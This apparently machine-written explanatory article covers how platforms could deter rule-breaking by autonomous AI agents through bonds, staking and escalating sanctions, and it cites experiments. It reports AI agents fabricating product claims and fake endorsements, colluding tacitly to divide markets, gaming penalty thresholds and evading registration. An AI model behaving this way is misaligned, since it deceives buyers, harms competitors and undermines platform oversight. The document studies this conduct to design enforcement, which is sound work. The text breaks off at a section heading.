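# Enforcing rules on autonomous AI agents that trade and act on shared platforms

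## What it takes to make rule-breaking unprofitable for an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading or posting, without a person approving each step. People and firms now run these agents on shared platforms, such as marketplaces, exchanges and social networks, where agents with different owners act under common rules. The agents often compete for the same customers or attention, and some can gain by breaking the rules. Most proposals for preventing this start from an old idea in the economics of law, that fewer people break a rule when they stand to lose more than they gain by breaking it.

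An AI agent might sell portable batteries on an online marketplace, writing its own listings and answering buyers' questions, with instructions to earn as much as it can. It can sell more by stating that the batteries have passed a fire-safety test, although nobody has tested them. The agent makes the claim, but the profit goes to its deployer, the person or firm that runs the agent and for whom it acts. The platform sets the rule against false claims and controls the seller's account. The false claim harms buyers, who pay for safety they do not get, and honest sellers, who lose those buyers. Hadfield (2024), a professor of law and economics, asked in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* whom such a buyer is supposed to sue.

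An agent can make false claims that its deployer did not want. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated a social network where language-model agents promoted products and competed for the votes of simulated users, under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. Violations included fabricated product claims and fake user endorsements. In one set of runs, half the agents used a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code, material unrelated to marketing. The other half used a model trained on good advice and secure code. The researchers told every agent to follow the rules, but the first half broke them at substantially higher rates.

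### Four stages of enforcement

Enforcement needs a rule, a way to detect violations, a sanction (a penalty for a detected violation) and a way to collect it. Researchers studying multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, worked out most of these parts well before language models. In 2007 Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, pointed out that enforcing one rule takes at least two more, one prescribing checks and one prescribing the reaction. In their organ transplant example, one rule forbids using racial data to allocate organs, a second requires random inspections every two months, and a third fines any hospital that breaks the first. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, describe a model that also includes a "controller", which monitors whether past sanctions worked, and a "legislator", which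 revises the rules accordingly.

For the battery seller, the rule might be that no listing may mention a safety test without a certificate, which is easier to apply than a general ban on misleading claims. A verifier, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether a violation took place. Verifiers make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt used a language model as the judge in their simulations and compared it with a more expensive one. The two agreed on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and the cheaper judge tended to miss violations rather than report false ones.

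The sanction can be a fine, a suspension, removal from the platform or a lower reputation score. With fines, collection is the stage that is easiest to overlook. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay. The two problems need different remedies, because better monitoring doesn't help collect a fine from an agent with no money.

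### The deterrence condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Applied to the battery seller, this takes three quantities:

- g, the extra profit from the false claim, over and above what an honest listing would earn;
- p, the chance that the platform detects the violation;
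- S, the sanction that follows detection.

If nobody detects the claim, the deployer is ahead by g. If the platform does detect it, the deployer is left with g − S. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives (1 − p)g + p(g − S), which simplifies to g − pS. Honest selling brings no extra profit, so the false claim stops paying once

pS ≥ g.

The deterrence condition is that the expected sanction must be at least as large as the gain. Suppose a rule-breaking claim brings in $100 and the platform detects one such claim in five. The sanction must be at least $500, because 20 percent of $500 is $100. If the platform also takes back the $100, a fine of $400 is enough, since detection still costs the deployer a total of $500. The required sanction grows quickly as detection gets worse.

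| Chance of detection | Sanction needed if the deployer keeps the $100 | Sanction needed if the platform takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | $100 |
| 20% | $500 | $400 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The gain has to include everything the violation earns before anyone stops it. If an agent copies the false claim into fifty listings and gains $100 from each, it has gained $5,000 by the time of a single inspection. A $500 fine covering all fifty listings would leave it with $4,500.

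Mistaken sanctions also weaken deterrence. If the platform wrongly punishes honest sellers with probability q, an honest seller expects to lose qS, and the condition becomes (p − q)S ≥ g. If the platform catches 20 percent of violations and wrongly punishes honest sellers 5 percent of the time, the sanction must rise from $500 to about $667.

Sanctions other than fines fit the same formula once they are converted to money. Becker did this for prison by counting a prisoner's lost earnings and the value of the lost freedom. By the same method, an agent that earns $50 a day loses $500 from a ten-day suspension, while a new account with no sales loses almost nothing.

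The simple form of the condition also assumes that the deployer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Becker's general version replaces money with utility. In that version, raising the punishment by a given percentage deters a risk-averse person more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and deters a risk-seeking person less. Under risk neutrality, only the product pS matters. Because detection costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker's model then favors catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme. In a marketplace, a more pressing obstacle is that the violator may be unable to pay the fine.

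### When the violator cannot pay

Suppose the platform can collect only the $200 in the battery seller's account, which includes the $100 gain. A $500 fine then takes only $200, so detection must rise from 20 percent to 50 percent to deter the claim. In general, if A is the most the platform can collect, p must be at least g/A. If A is less than g, even certain detection won't deter the seller.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such people engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do.

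A numerical example shows the second effect. Suppose an untested battery could start a fire that does $100,000 of damage, and the deployer could cut the chance of this from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $500 on checking its suppliers. The check is worth making, since it prevents $1,000 of expected damage. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays regardless of care, a deployer with only $30,000 to lose would save just $300 in expected liability, so it skips the check. Under a negligence rule, the same deployer owes nothing if it makes the check and faces an expected loss of $600 if it doesn't, so it is better off spending the $500. Shavell proves that a negligence rule leads people to take proper care at some levels of wealth where strict liability does not, though the very poor take too little care under either rule.

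Insurance does not solve this by itself, because the people who most need cover have the least reason to buy it. If the deployer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses it would never have had to bear. Shavell therefore considers compulsory insurance, which works well where insurers can observe how careful their customers are and can backfire where they cannot. His other remedies include minimum assets for anyone entering the activity (to which he returned in Shavell 2005), liability for related parties who have money and some control, direct safety regulation, and criminal penalties. Several of these ideas reappear under other names in the proposals for AI agents. Prison is the clear exception, at least for the software. Grossi and colleagues saw no useful electronic equivalent of it.

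### Punishing a violation or preventing it

A platform can also try to make the violation impossible. Grossi and colleagues call this "regimentation" and reserve "enforcement" for reactions to violations that have already happened. A chess program that doesn't let players move a rook diagonally regiments the rules of chess, while a tournament referee who orders a player to take back an illegal move enforces them. On the battery marketplace, the platform could hold every listing that mentions a safety test until the testing laboratory confirms the certificate. If the check is reliable, it no longer matters how large the fine is or whether the deployer can pay it.

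One reason to use sanctions, according to *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), is that regimenting every action so that rules cannot be broken is often difficult or impossible. For example, a platform can check a certificate number far more easily than whether "long-lasting" is a fair description. Prevention also slows everyone down, including the honest. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that completes no delivery until the addressee has opened the parcel and confirmed its condition. Any damage would be recorded, but everyone would have to wait at home for their parcels.

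Prevention does not eliminate the need for sanctions either. If the agent can upload a forged certificate, the platform needs a rule against forgery, and that rule needs its own checks and penalties. Grossi and colleagues thought that one layer of enforcement would be enough in an electronic institution, because its designers would program the enforcers and could rely on them. They added that this might change if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers. Even without outside agents, the assumption that enforcers are reliable is hard to apply to a language model that misses violations.

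Competition authorities use fines to punish collusion, and they also remove the signals that companies could use to coordinate prices. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) contrasts two European Commission cases. In 2016, the Commission fined a truck makers' cartel €2.93 billion. In the other case, container shipping lines were signaling future price rises through public announcements, and the Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions without fining them.

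### What the condition assumes

The deterrence condition assumes an actor that weighs costs, persists long enough to bear them, owns something reachable and can be tied to the harm. Each assumption is less secure for AI agents than for human traders. Yan and colleagues report that researchers built some earlier software agents to weigh the cost of a violation against the chance of detection. For agents built on language models, Hadfield and Koh warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that nobody can be sure what the agents are optimizing. Experiments such as *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) test compliance directly, in that case by telling an agent that audits almost never happen. Persistence is doubtful because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, a deployer can copy, alter or restart an agent at almost no cost. Hadfield and Koh also observe that the law would first have to create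 a way for agents to hold property that a court could seize. The deployer may be no easier to reach. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists principals who are out of jurisdiction, dead, judgment-proof or difficult to locate. Tying an agent to a harm is hard without a registration system, and harder when the harm arises among many agents and no single agent caused it. Kolt (2026) concludes that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

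These doubts weigh less when the sanction reaches a solvent deployer. The battery agent may be indifferent to a fine, but the firm that pays it can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Grossi and colleagues made a similar point about simple agents, for which a sanction works mainly as an incentive for the developer to redesign them. Much therefore depends on whether a proposal acts on the agent, on the deployer or on the transaction itself. There are five main proposals:

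- Deployers could post bonds, money or other assets that they forfeit on a defined violation, as in the collateral scheme of *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) or the deposits of computing credits suggested in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026).
- Platforms could publish their rules together with a scale of sanctions that rises after repeated violations, an arrangement that Idowu and colleagues outline for fines, restrictions and exclusion.
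- Agents could report one another's violations, which is the approach Ye and Steinhardt test, so that detection no longer depends on the platform alone.
- Platforms could impose mandatory procedures, steps such as registration or a limit check that an agent must complete before its action takes effect.
- The law could hold the people and firms behind agents liable, and the preprint of Kolt's article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), suggests dividing that liability according to who can prevent the harm beforehand and who has the resources to remedy it afterwards.

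## The case for bonds posted in advance

A fine fails when the platform cannot collect it. A bond avoids this problem because the platform takes the money before the agent may act. In the deterrence condition, the bond sets a minimum for A, the most that the platform can collect. This helps when the platform detects a violation but cannot find or bill whoever is responsible. The bond does not raise p, the chance of detection.

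### Harm with no one to sue

Eric Alston, of the University of Wyoming's law school, makes the legal case for such bonds in *Whom Do You Sue?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). A civil lawsuit ends in a money judgment, which requires an identifiable defendant who can pay. Alston accepts that courts will sometimes find one, such as a deployer who ignored warnings or a developer who shipped a defect. But the person behind an agent may be pseudonymous, without assets a court can seize, or outside the court's jurisdiction. There may also be no single culprit. A hundred trading agents might each sell a small holding when a price dips and together cause a crash that ruins other investors, although no single sale was harmful.

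Alston argues that where both problems occur together, automated penalties arranged in advance are the most effective way to collect. For a wider group, including deployers whom a court can identify but who have little money, the argument is about deterrence. Forfeiture is immediate, unlike a lawsuit, and a mechanical trigger leaves less to argue about than a legal doctrine. The loss also falls on resources the agent itself controls, so an agent that weighs costs will take it into account directly.

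The law does not yet let AI agents own property, so for now the money in a bond will usually belong to the deployer. The bond will work mainly by giving the deployer a reason to supervise the agent.

### What the bond has to include

Alston combines five features. Each has precedents, but Alston knows of no other proposal for AI agents that has all of them. On a marketplace or an exchange they could work like this:

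- **Coverage comes with the credential.** An agent needs a credential, a verifiable digital proof of identity, to trade at all. The platform issues one only after the bond arrives, so no agent can trade without cover.
- **The platform holds the money and has priority.** The deployer cannot spend the bond or move it abroad. If the deployer goes bankrupt, its other creditors come after the platform.
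- **Forfeiture is automatic.** When a testing laboratory reports that a battery seller's certificate number is false, a program transfers the money without a lawsuit.
- **Exclusion uses the same credential.** The platform cancels the credential, and the agent loses its access along with its bond.
- **The bond covers diffuse harm to third parties.** Investors whom the hundred trading agents ruined could draw on the agents' bonds, even if they had never dealt with any of those agents.

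Automatic forfeiture is difficult to use when harm is diffuse. A program can check a certificate number, but it cannot easily decide which of a hundred trading agents caused a crash. The exchange could use a program to charge every agent that sold more than a set amount during the fall, but this would also take money from agents that sold for ordinary reasons.

### Evidence from blockchains

Alston considers these institutions already tested in practice, both in high-volume commercial venues that hold reserves and on blockchains that use staking. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. On a staked network, the operators of those computers, called validators, deposit a stake, and the network takes part of it if they break the rules. This penalty is called slashing. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025)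 surveys the penalties on the largest of these networks.

On Ethereum, the largest staked network, validators propose blocks of transactions and sign attestations that other validators' blocks are valid. A validator loses stake and its place on the network for any of three possible attacks: proposing two blocks at once, signing two attestations for the same span of transactions, or signing an attestation that overlaps an earlier one. A validator that goes offline loses much less, although the penalty grows with time. If many validators commit the same offense in the same period, each loses more, because one person could secretly control them all.

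The network penalizes both software faults and attacks because it cannot distinguish between them. Operators responded by building safeguards against accidental violations, and some, such as the staking company Everstake, advertise that the network has never penalized their Ethereum validators. This is good evidence that automatic forfeiture makes operators more careful. It is less clear how much misconduct forfeiture prevents, because confounding factors make it hard to identify the effects of different penalties, as Alston and colleagues note. They also found that pseudonymity undermines permanent exclusion, because a validator can rejoin under another name.

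Ethereum's experience applies best to violations that a program can prove. Two conflicting signatures are proof that any computer can check, but no comparable proof exists that a product description is misleading. A marketplace could therefore copy Ethereum's approach for forged certificates, but would need a more fallible verifier for most other false claims.

### How large a bond must be

Alston deliberately proposes no "optimal" bond. An agent, or the process that deploys and adjusts it, will take any penalty rule into account when optimizing, and agents adapt to rules faster and more completely than people usually do. If an agent on a marketplace forfeits its bond after three forged certificates in a month, it may learn to forge two. Alston discusses which triggers resist manipulation, which ways of holding resources keep them within reach, and where people still need discretion. On this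 view, it is good for platforms to keep using different rules.

This is a good reason not to look for one formula that suits every platform. A platform still has to choose an amount, however, and the deterrence condition gives a minimum. If an agent gains g from each violation and can commit n violations before the first check, its exposure is ng. If that check detects the misconduct with probability p, the bond must be at least

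B = ng/p.

Suppose the battery seller gains $100 from each false claim and can make 300 of them before anyone checks, so its exposure is $30,000. If the check is 50 percent likely to detect the claims, the bond must be $60,000. This assumes that the deployer keeps the gains and that the platform takes the whole bond. If the platform could also recover the $30,000, a bond of $30,000 would be enough.

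An agent's speed affects n. An agent that makes one false claim a minute can make 300 in five hours. If the platform checked every hour instead of every five, the agent could make only 60 between checks, and the necessary bond would fall to $12,000. A limit on new listings would have the same effect. For a fast agent, frequent checks can therefore replace much of the bond.

A bond large enough to deter an agent may still be too small to compensate its victims. The size needed for deterrence depends on what the agent gains by breaking the rules, and victims can lose more than that. If an agent makes 300 false claims that each cost buyers $400, the damage is $120,000, and a $60,000 bond repays only half of it.

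Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, worked out stakes for a system in which agents with different owners perform tasks together. Smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically, hold the stakes and slash them when an agent misses a deadline, for example, or runs different code from the code it registered. Most of these triggers take only part of the stake, so the formula includes the share that a cheating agent loses:

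stake > expected gain / (chance of detection × share of the stake lost).

To estimate the chance of detection, Ruan and Zhang suppose three agents perform the same task and the system accepts a result on which two agree. Each honest agent has a 50 percent chance of noticing a subtle manipulation. If all three are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If one is colluding, the chance falls to 75 percent. If two are colluding, they outvote the third and the chance is zero. Ruan and Zhang assume each agent is willing to collude with probability 12 percent, which gives an overall detection rate of 80.5 percent.

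If a cheating agent also loses about a third of its stake, the minimum stake for a task worth $100,000, all of which a cheat could steal, is about $376,000. Using more agents to check one another improves detection and lowers the minimum stake, but the system has to pay for the extra work.

| Agents performing the task | Chance of detection | Minimum stake for each | Daily cost of the locked capital, at 10% a year | Cost of performing the task |
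|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.5% | $376,259 | $103 | 1× |
| 5 | 93.4% | $324,293 | $89 | 1.67× |
| 7 | 97.8% | $309,819 | $85 | 2.33× |

Ruan and Zhang recommend five agents for tasks of this value, and a stake three times the minimum in case the estimates are wrong. The stakes in their prototype are far smaller, between $0.38 and $5. The smallest deters rule-breaking only when the gain is below about ten cents, and by the same formula the largest deters it for gains up to about $1.33. They offer these stakes to illustrate the mechanism and warn against relying on them when real money is at risk.

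The stake is as high as $324,000 largely because the system takes only a third of it. If the system took all of it, a stake of about $107,000 would deter the same theft, and the locked capital would cost about $29 a day. The cheat would lose $107,000 in either case. Taking only a third leaves money to cover another violation, but it triples what every honest agent has to lock up.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Ruan and Zhang assume that 90 percent of agents would be willing to collude in an open system without deposits, and that a registration deposit reduces this to 12 percent. In the prototype that deposit is worth about $2.50, which seems too small to have such a large effect. With a less optimistic assumption about the deposit, the minimum stake with three agents rises to $509,000. The agents may also miss the same things, especially if they all run on the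 same model. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, three agents would detect no more cheating than one would, and the stake would have to be $631,000. If none of the checks can detect a form of cheating, no stake is large enough to deter it.

### The cost of entry

An honest agent gets its stake back, so its cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere. That comes to $89 a day, far more than the $0.10 to $1 that Ruan and Zhang give as the typical cost of running a language model for one task. They acknowledge that only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part in the most valuable tasks, which may concentrate the work among wealthy incumbents even though the system was meant to be open to anyone.

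The same problem would arise on the battery marketplace. If capital costs 10 percent a year, a $60,000 bond costs about $16 a day, or about a third of the income of an agent that earns $50 a day. A small firm that has to borrow at 25 percent would pay about $41 a day and keep only $9. The bond would keep out honest newcomers along with dishonest ones, and the large sellers that remained would face less competition.

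Very large stakes might also make cheating more attractive if locking up the stake costs more than honest work pays. The model of stakes and reputation in *Tempting the Agent* (2026) assumes that this cost never exceeds the pay.

The platform can reduce the barrier by limiting what a newcomer can do. If a new seller may publish only ten listings before its first check, its exposure is $1,000 and its bond is $2,000. Even at 25 percent interest, the bond costs less than $1.50 a day. The platform could raise both the limit and the bond as the seller grows. Newcomers would expand slowly, which also favors incumbents, but much less than a $60,000 deposit would.

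Small operators could also share a bond. Ruan and Zhang suggest a pool, in which several operators contribute to one stake and split any losses. This makes entry cheaper, but it works well only if the members are unlikely to lose their stakes at the same time.

### Pooled bonds and shared models

Suppose that 100 sellers each need a $60,000 bond and together put $600,000 into a pool, enough to cover ten forfeitures. If each seller independently has a 1 percent chance of forfeiting its bond in any month, there will be about one forfeiture a month on average, and almost never more than ten. Now suppose that all the sellers use the same AI model, and that once in a hundred months a faulty update makes all of them break the same rule. The average is still one forfeiture a month, but all 100 happen at once, and the pool can pay only a tenth of the $6 million in claims.

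*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2026) analyzes a closely related problem in blockchain restaking, where capital that already secures a blockchain also serves as collateral for other services. Several commitments can lead to slashing at once because they depend on the same operator, software or cloud provider.

In their model, the variance of a pool's losses is proportional to

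G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H].

Here G is the total amount pledged, and ρ is the correlation between slashing events. H measures how concentrated the capital is. It is 1 if all the capital backs a single commitment and 0.1 if the capital is spread evenly over ten. If the events are independent, ρ is zero, and spreading a fixed amount of capital evenly over ten commitments cuts the variance by 90 percent. If ρ is 0.3, the same spreading cuts the variance by only 63 percent, and adding more commitments can't cut it by more than 70 percent.

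Reusing the capital is much riskier than spreading it. If the same money backs all ten commitments in full, G is ten times as large and the variance is a hundred times as large as when the money is divided among them. Zhang and colleagues also ran stress tests on synthetic data. In the tests with the strongest common cause of failure, allowing more reuse multiplied the rewards by 2.47 and the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases by 3.77.

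If this carries over to AI agents, platforms should judge a bond pool by the number of different models its members use as well as by the number of members. A pool of a thousand sellers who all use the same model may be little safer than a pool of one. The platform could limit the share of a pool that backs agents on any single model, or forbid operators from pledging the same money on several platforms. Copying Ethereum's heavier penalties for simultaneous failures would encourage deployers to choose different models, but careful deployers would then face the heaviest penalties when a popular model that someone else built had a fault.

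### Trading a bond for capped liability

Deployers may resist posting bonds unless they get something in return. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) offers them a limit on what they can lose. The proposal covers agents that affect a definable community, such as an agent that allocates power on a municipal grid. In each period, people who benefit from the agent pay to authorize it, and people whom it harms pay to halt it. The payments are added up with a formula that gives many small contributors more weight than a single large one. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a license to use a certain amount of computing power.

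The deployer posts a bond before the period begins. If the agent causes verified harm, the deployer loses the bond, and the money goes to the objectors the agent harmed. In exchange, the deployer can lose no more than the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorized limits. If the agent exceeds those limits, the deployer's liability has no cap. By posting a large bond, the deployer also shows the community that it is confident in the agent.

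A deployer might agree to post a bond if the bond also caps its liability. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 million in damage. Without a cap, a solvent deployer expects to pay $20,000 a year. With its liability capped at a $60,000 bond, it expects to forfeit $1,200 a year and pay about $6,000 a year for the capital, a saving of about $12,800.

The victims are worse off because they receive at most $60,000 of the $1 million. The deployer also has less reason to be careful. A $2,000 precaution that halved the risk would prevent $10,000 of expected damage a year but save the deployer only $600. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, but here the rules create it for a deployer who could have paid in full. The cap makes more sense when no court could otherwise reach the deployer. It also matters less when harm is small and reversible, and Chandra and colleagues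 exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their proposal.

Someone also has to decide whether harm occurred. This takes an audit or something like a court, because specialized hardware can confirm which model ran, how much computing power it used and whether it stayed inside a restricted environment, but not whether the result was harmful. Chandra and colleagues would let the parties challenge the finding and appeal it. They consider their proposal suitable where the outcome is easy to establish, such as whether the grid stayed up or a fund lost money, and unsuitable where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested.

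This leaves out much of what Alston wants bonds to cover. Only people who paid to halt the agent can receive compensation, so a bystander who had never heard of it would get nothing. Chandra and colleagues also list adversarial trading agents as a poor fit, because such agents have no natural community to authorize them.

### Agents with no owner

Some agents may have no deployer to post a bond or accept a cap. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson of Harvard call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a person or institution that the law can hold to account. The agent's creator may have died, released it on purpose or hidden behind an empty shell company. They ask, as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, whether requiring such agents to hold capital would make them behave better.

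They argue that three conditions must hold for the threat of losing money to work. The agent must keep the same identity from the violation to the penalty. It must value money, which is likely if it needs to buy computing power to keep running. And a legal system must be able to threaten its assets, which requires a way to trace the agent's actions, enough assets within reach to matter, and courts that decide cases consistently. Since agents may generate far more disputes than human judges can handle, the courts would need their own AI systems, and someone would have to ensure that those systems were trustworthy.

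The requirement is also partly circular, because an agent that must post capital before it can register must first earn or borrow the money while unregistered. Cowen and Pearson still expect most agents to register, because money outside the legal system is hard to use for buying property or enforcing contracts. Like Ruan and Zhang, they worry about setting the amount too high. A capital requirement acts as a tax, and an 80 percent requirement for banks, for example, would push lending toward less regulated firms.

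Cowen and Pearson think bonds are most promising for agents that are mostly well-behaved but occasionally tempted to cut corners. A malicious agent could use cryptocurrency or pay a person to open an account for it. Penalties might also teach well-behaved agents to treat a violation as something they can pay for. But even if bonds deter nobody, they can compensate victims. Cowen and Pearson compare this with maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is unknown or insolvent.

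In a largely sympathetic reply the same month, the economist James Broughel pointed out a central difficulty: the essay imposes a requirement on an agent that, by definition, has nobody to comply with it. He argues that in practice the duty falls on the companies the agent needs, such as computing providers and payment firms, which would be liable for serving an unregistered agent. Nobody could force the agent to register, but it would find it very hard to get the services it needs without doing so.

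Regulators have misused this kind of pressure. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pushed banks to drop lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun dealers. Broughel objects to the choice of targets and the lack of a law authorizing the operation, but considers the method legitimate when a public law authorizes its use against conduct that nobody defends. Some agents will evade the rule with stolen credentials or private hardware, but people also evade the rules that make banks identify their customers, and regulators keep those rules because they help somewhat. Broughel concludes that capital requirements can constrain agents that depend on lawful companies, which may be most of them, but mostly won't constrain fully independent agents.

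Broughel also suggests a small fee on every transaction, which computing providers and payment firms would collect. It would cost ordinary users almost nothing and make abuse at very high volume unprofitable, much as a charge of one cent per message would end email spam. A fee needs no verifier and locks up no capital, so it avoids two of the main difficulties with bonds. But it works only when each abusive act earns very little. A one-cent fee would not deter the battery seller, who gains $100 from each false claim.

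## The case for published rules with escalating sanctions

A bond costs every agent something, even those that will never break a rule. A platform could instead publish a scale of penalties and penalize only the agents it catches, starting with a warning and moving up to fines and suspension if violations continue. An honest newcomer would then need no capital to enter. Since fines come out of an agent's current earnings, this approach works best where the platform handles the agents' payments and can deduct the money itself.

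Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (*Institutional AI*, 2026) built and tested a system of this kind on language-model agents running competing firms. They argue that platforms should govern the market and treat the agents in it as black boxes. If an agent responds to profit, a platform can make compliance the more profitable choice without knowing what else the agent is pursuing, or whether its training will keep it compliant when breaking a rule is profitable. They use the deterrence condition to check whether compliance is more profitable, and measure the gain from breaking a rule as the extra profit per round from collusion.

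### From written norms to enforced rules

In a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, the same team (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory, using a grammar of institutions from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. In this grammar, a norm states who must do what, and when. It becomes a rule when it also states the penalty for not complying. An instruction in an agent's prompt is therefore only a norm. People often follow norms anyway, out of guilt or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents have a reliable equivalent, so their system relies entirely on penalties.

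The idea goes back to the electronic institutions that researchers built in the early 2000s for software agents with different owners. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes an electronic institution as a machine-readable list of roles and norms, together with a program that admits agents and applies sanctions. Designers drew up the rules in a tool called ISLANDER, and a second program, AMELI, ran them. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) notes that AMELI already enforced the rules independently of how the agents worked inside.

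This tradition also used escalating sanctions. In an example from *Governing Governance* (2017), a train passenger must buy a ticket, a passenger without one must pay a fine, and the guard must remove from the train anyone who refuses to pay. Sanctions also leave room for justified violations, such as speeding in an emergency, which a system that made speeding impossible would prevent.

### How the governance graph works

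The central part of the system is a governance graph, a diagram of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the experiment, a firm could be active, warned, fined or suspended, and a fined firm could pass through a temporary "credited" standing on its way back. The graph operates as follows:

1. Before any agent acts, the platform publishes a file that lists the standings, the permitted moves, the triggers and the penalties. A cryptographic digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, identifies the version in force.
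2. In each round, a detector examines public market data, such as quantities and market shares. When a statistic crosses a threshold, the detector opens a case and attaches the evidence. It uses fixed formulas, not a language model.
3. The published file determines which move follows from the case and the firm's current standing. For an active firm, this is usually a warning.
4. A program called the controller checks that the file allows the move and that enough time has passed since the last one. It then applies the penalty. It cannot apply one that the file does not declare.
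5. The controller records the case, the evidence and the penalty in a permanent log, which it can add to but not edit.
6. Warnings and suspensions expire after a set time. A fined firm can return to good standing through a run of clean rounds, or earn credits that reduce its fines.

Graduated sanctions are one of eight principles that Ostrom identified in communities that successfully manage a shared resource, according to *From Firms to Computation* (2025). For AI agents, Pierucci and colleagues compare them with a simpler graph with only two standings, active and suspended. This graph is easy for agents and auditors to understand, but it punishes a small pricing anomaly as heavily as systematic manipulation. Cautious agents may then avoid legitimate competition, while aggressive ones accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business. More standings allow finer distinctions but also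 give the platform more settings to get wrong.

Mild early sanctions also do little harm when a detector makes a mistake, and they alert the deployer, who may not know what its agent is doing. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a similar ladder of sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, adds that some agents have no memory of past penalties and some deployers never respond. In those cases, limiting how often the agent may act still contains the damage, even if it deters nobody.

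Letting agents earn lower fines matters because an agent that already pays the maximum fine has little to lose from another violation. In the experiment, a firm earned a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and could use it to lower its fine by one level. A firm could hold up to three credits, which decayed over ten rounds.

### A market with two firms and two goods

The researchers tested the graph in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two farms that sell grain at the same market are in roughly this position, since neither sets the price but each can raise it by bringing less.

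In the experiment, each firm made two goods, A and B, and could produce at most 100 units in total per round. The price of each good was $100 minus $0.50 for each unit of that good on sale. Firm 1 could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 had the opposite costs. If each firm maximizes its own profit given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the good it can make for $40 and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. This outcome, the Cournot-Nash equilibrium, was the benchmark for competition.

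The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each makes 60 units of the good it produces more cheaply and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round, a gain of about $356. Either firm could then earn $200 more in a single round by entering the other's market, but it would risk retaliation.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) showed that language-model agents often divided a market without being told to. The agents could not talk to each other, yet an agent that had left a market never went back. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers divide a market or keep prices high without an agreement.

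Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six configurations. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes from round to round. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes:

- With no rules, the prompt asked the agent only to maximize its firm's long-run profit.
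- With a written prohibition, the prompt also banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firm.
- With the governance graph, each firm received a notice every round with its standing, its penalties and advice on how to recover. The fines were 35, 75 and 100 percent of the firm's profit for the round, rising with repeated violations, and at least $200. A suspension stopped the firm from producing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

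The researchers scored each run for collusion from tier 0 (none) to tier 4 (severe), based on two statistics. Concentration measures how far one firm dominates the sales of a good. It is the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split the sales equally and 1 when one firm has them all. Specialization measures how unevenly a firm divides its production between the two goods. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialization was more than two and a half times the competitive level.

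| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. If it had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about 3 percent of the time. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. However, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (X, 2026) found no violations in 384 trials of a different task with a detailed written rule alone.

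### Violations continued under the fines

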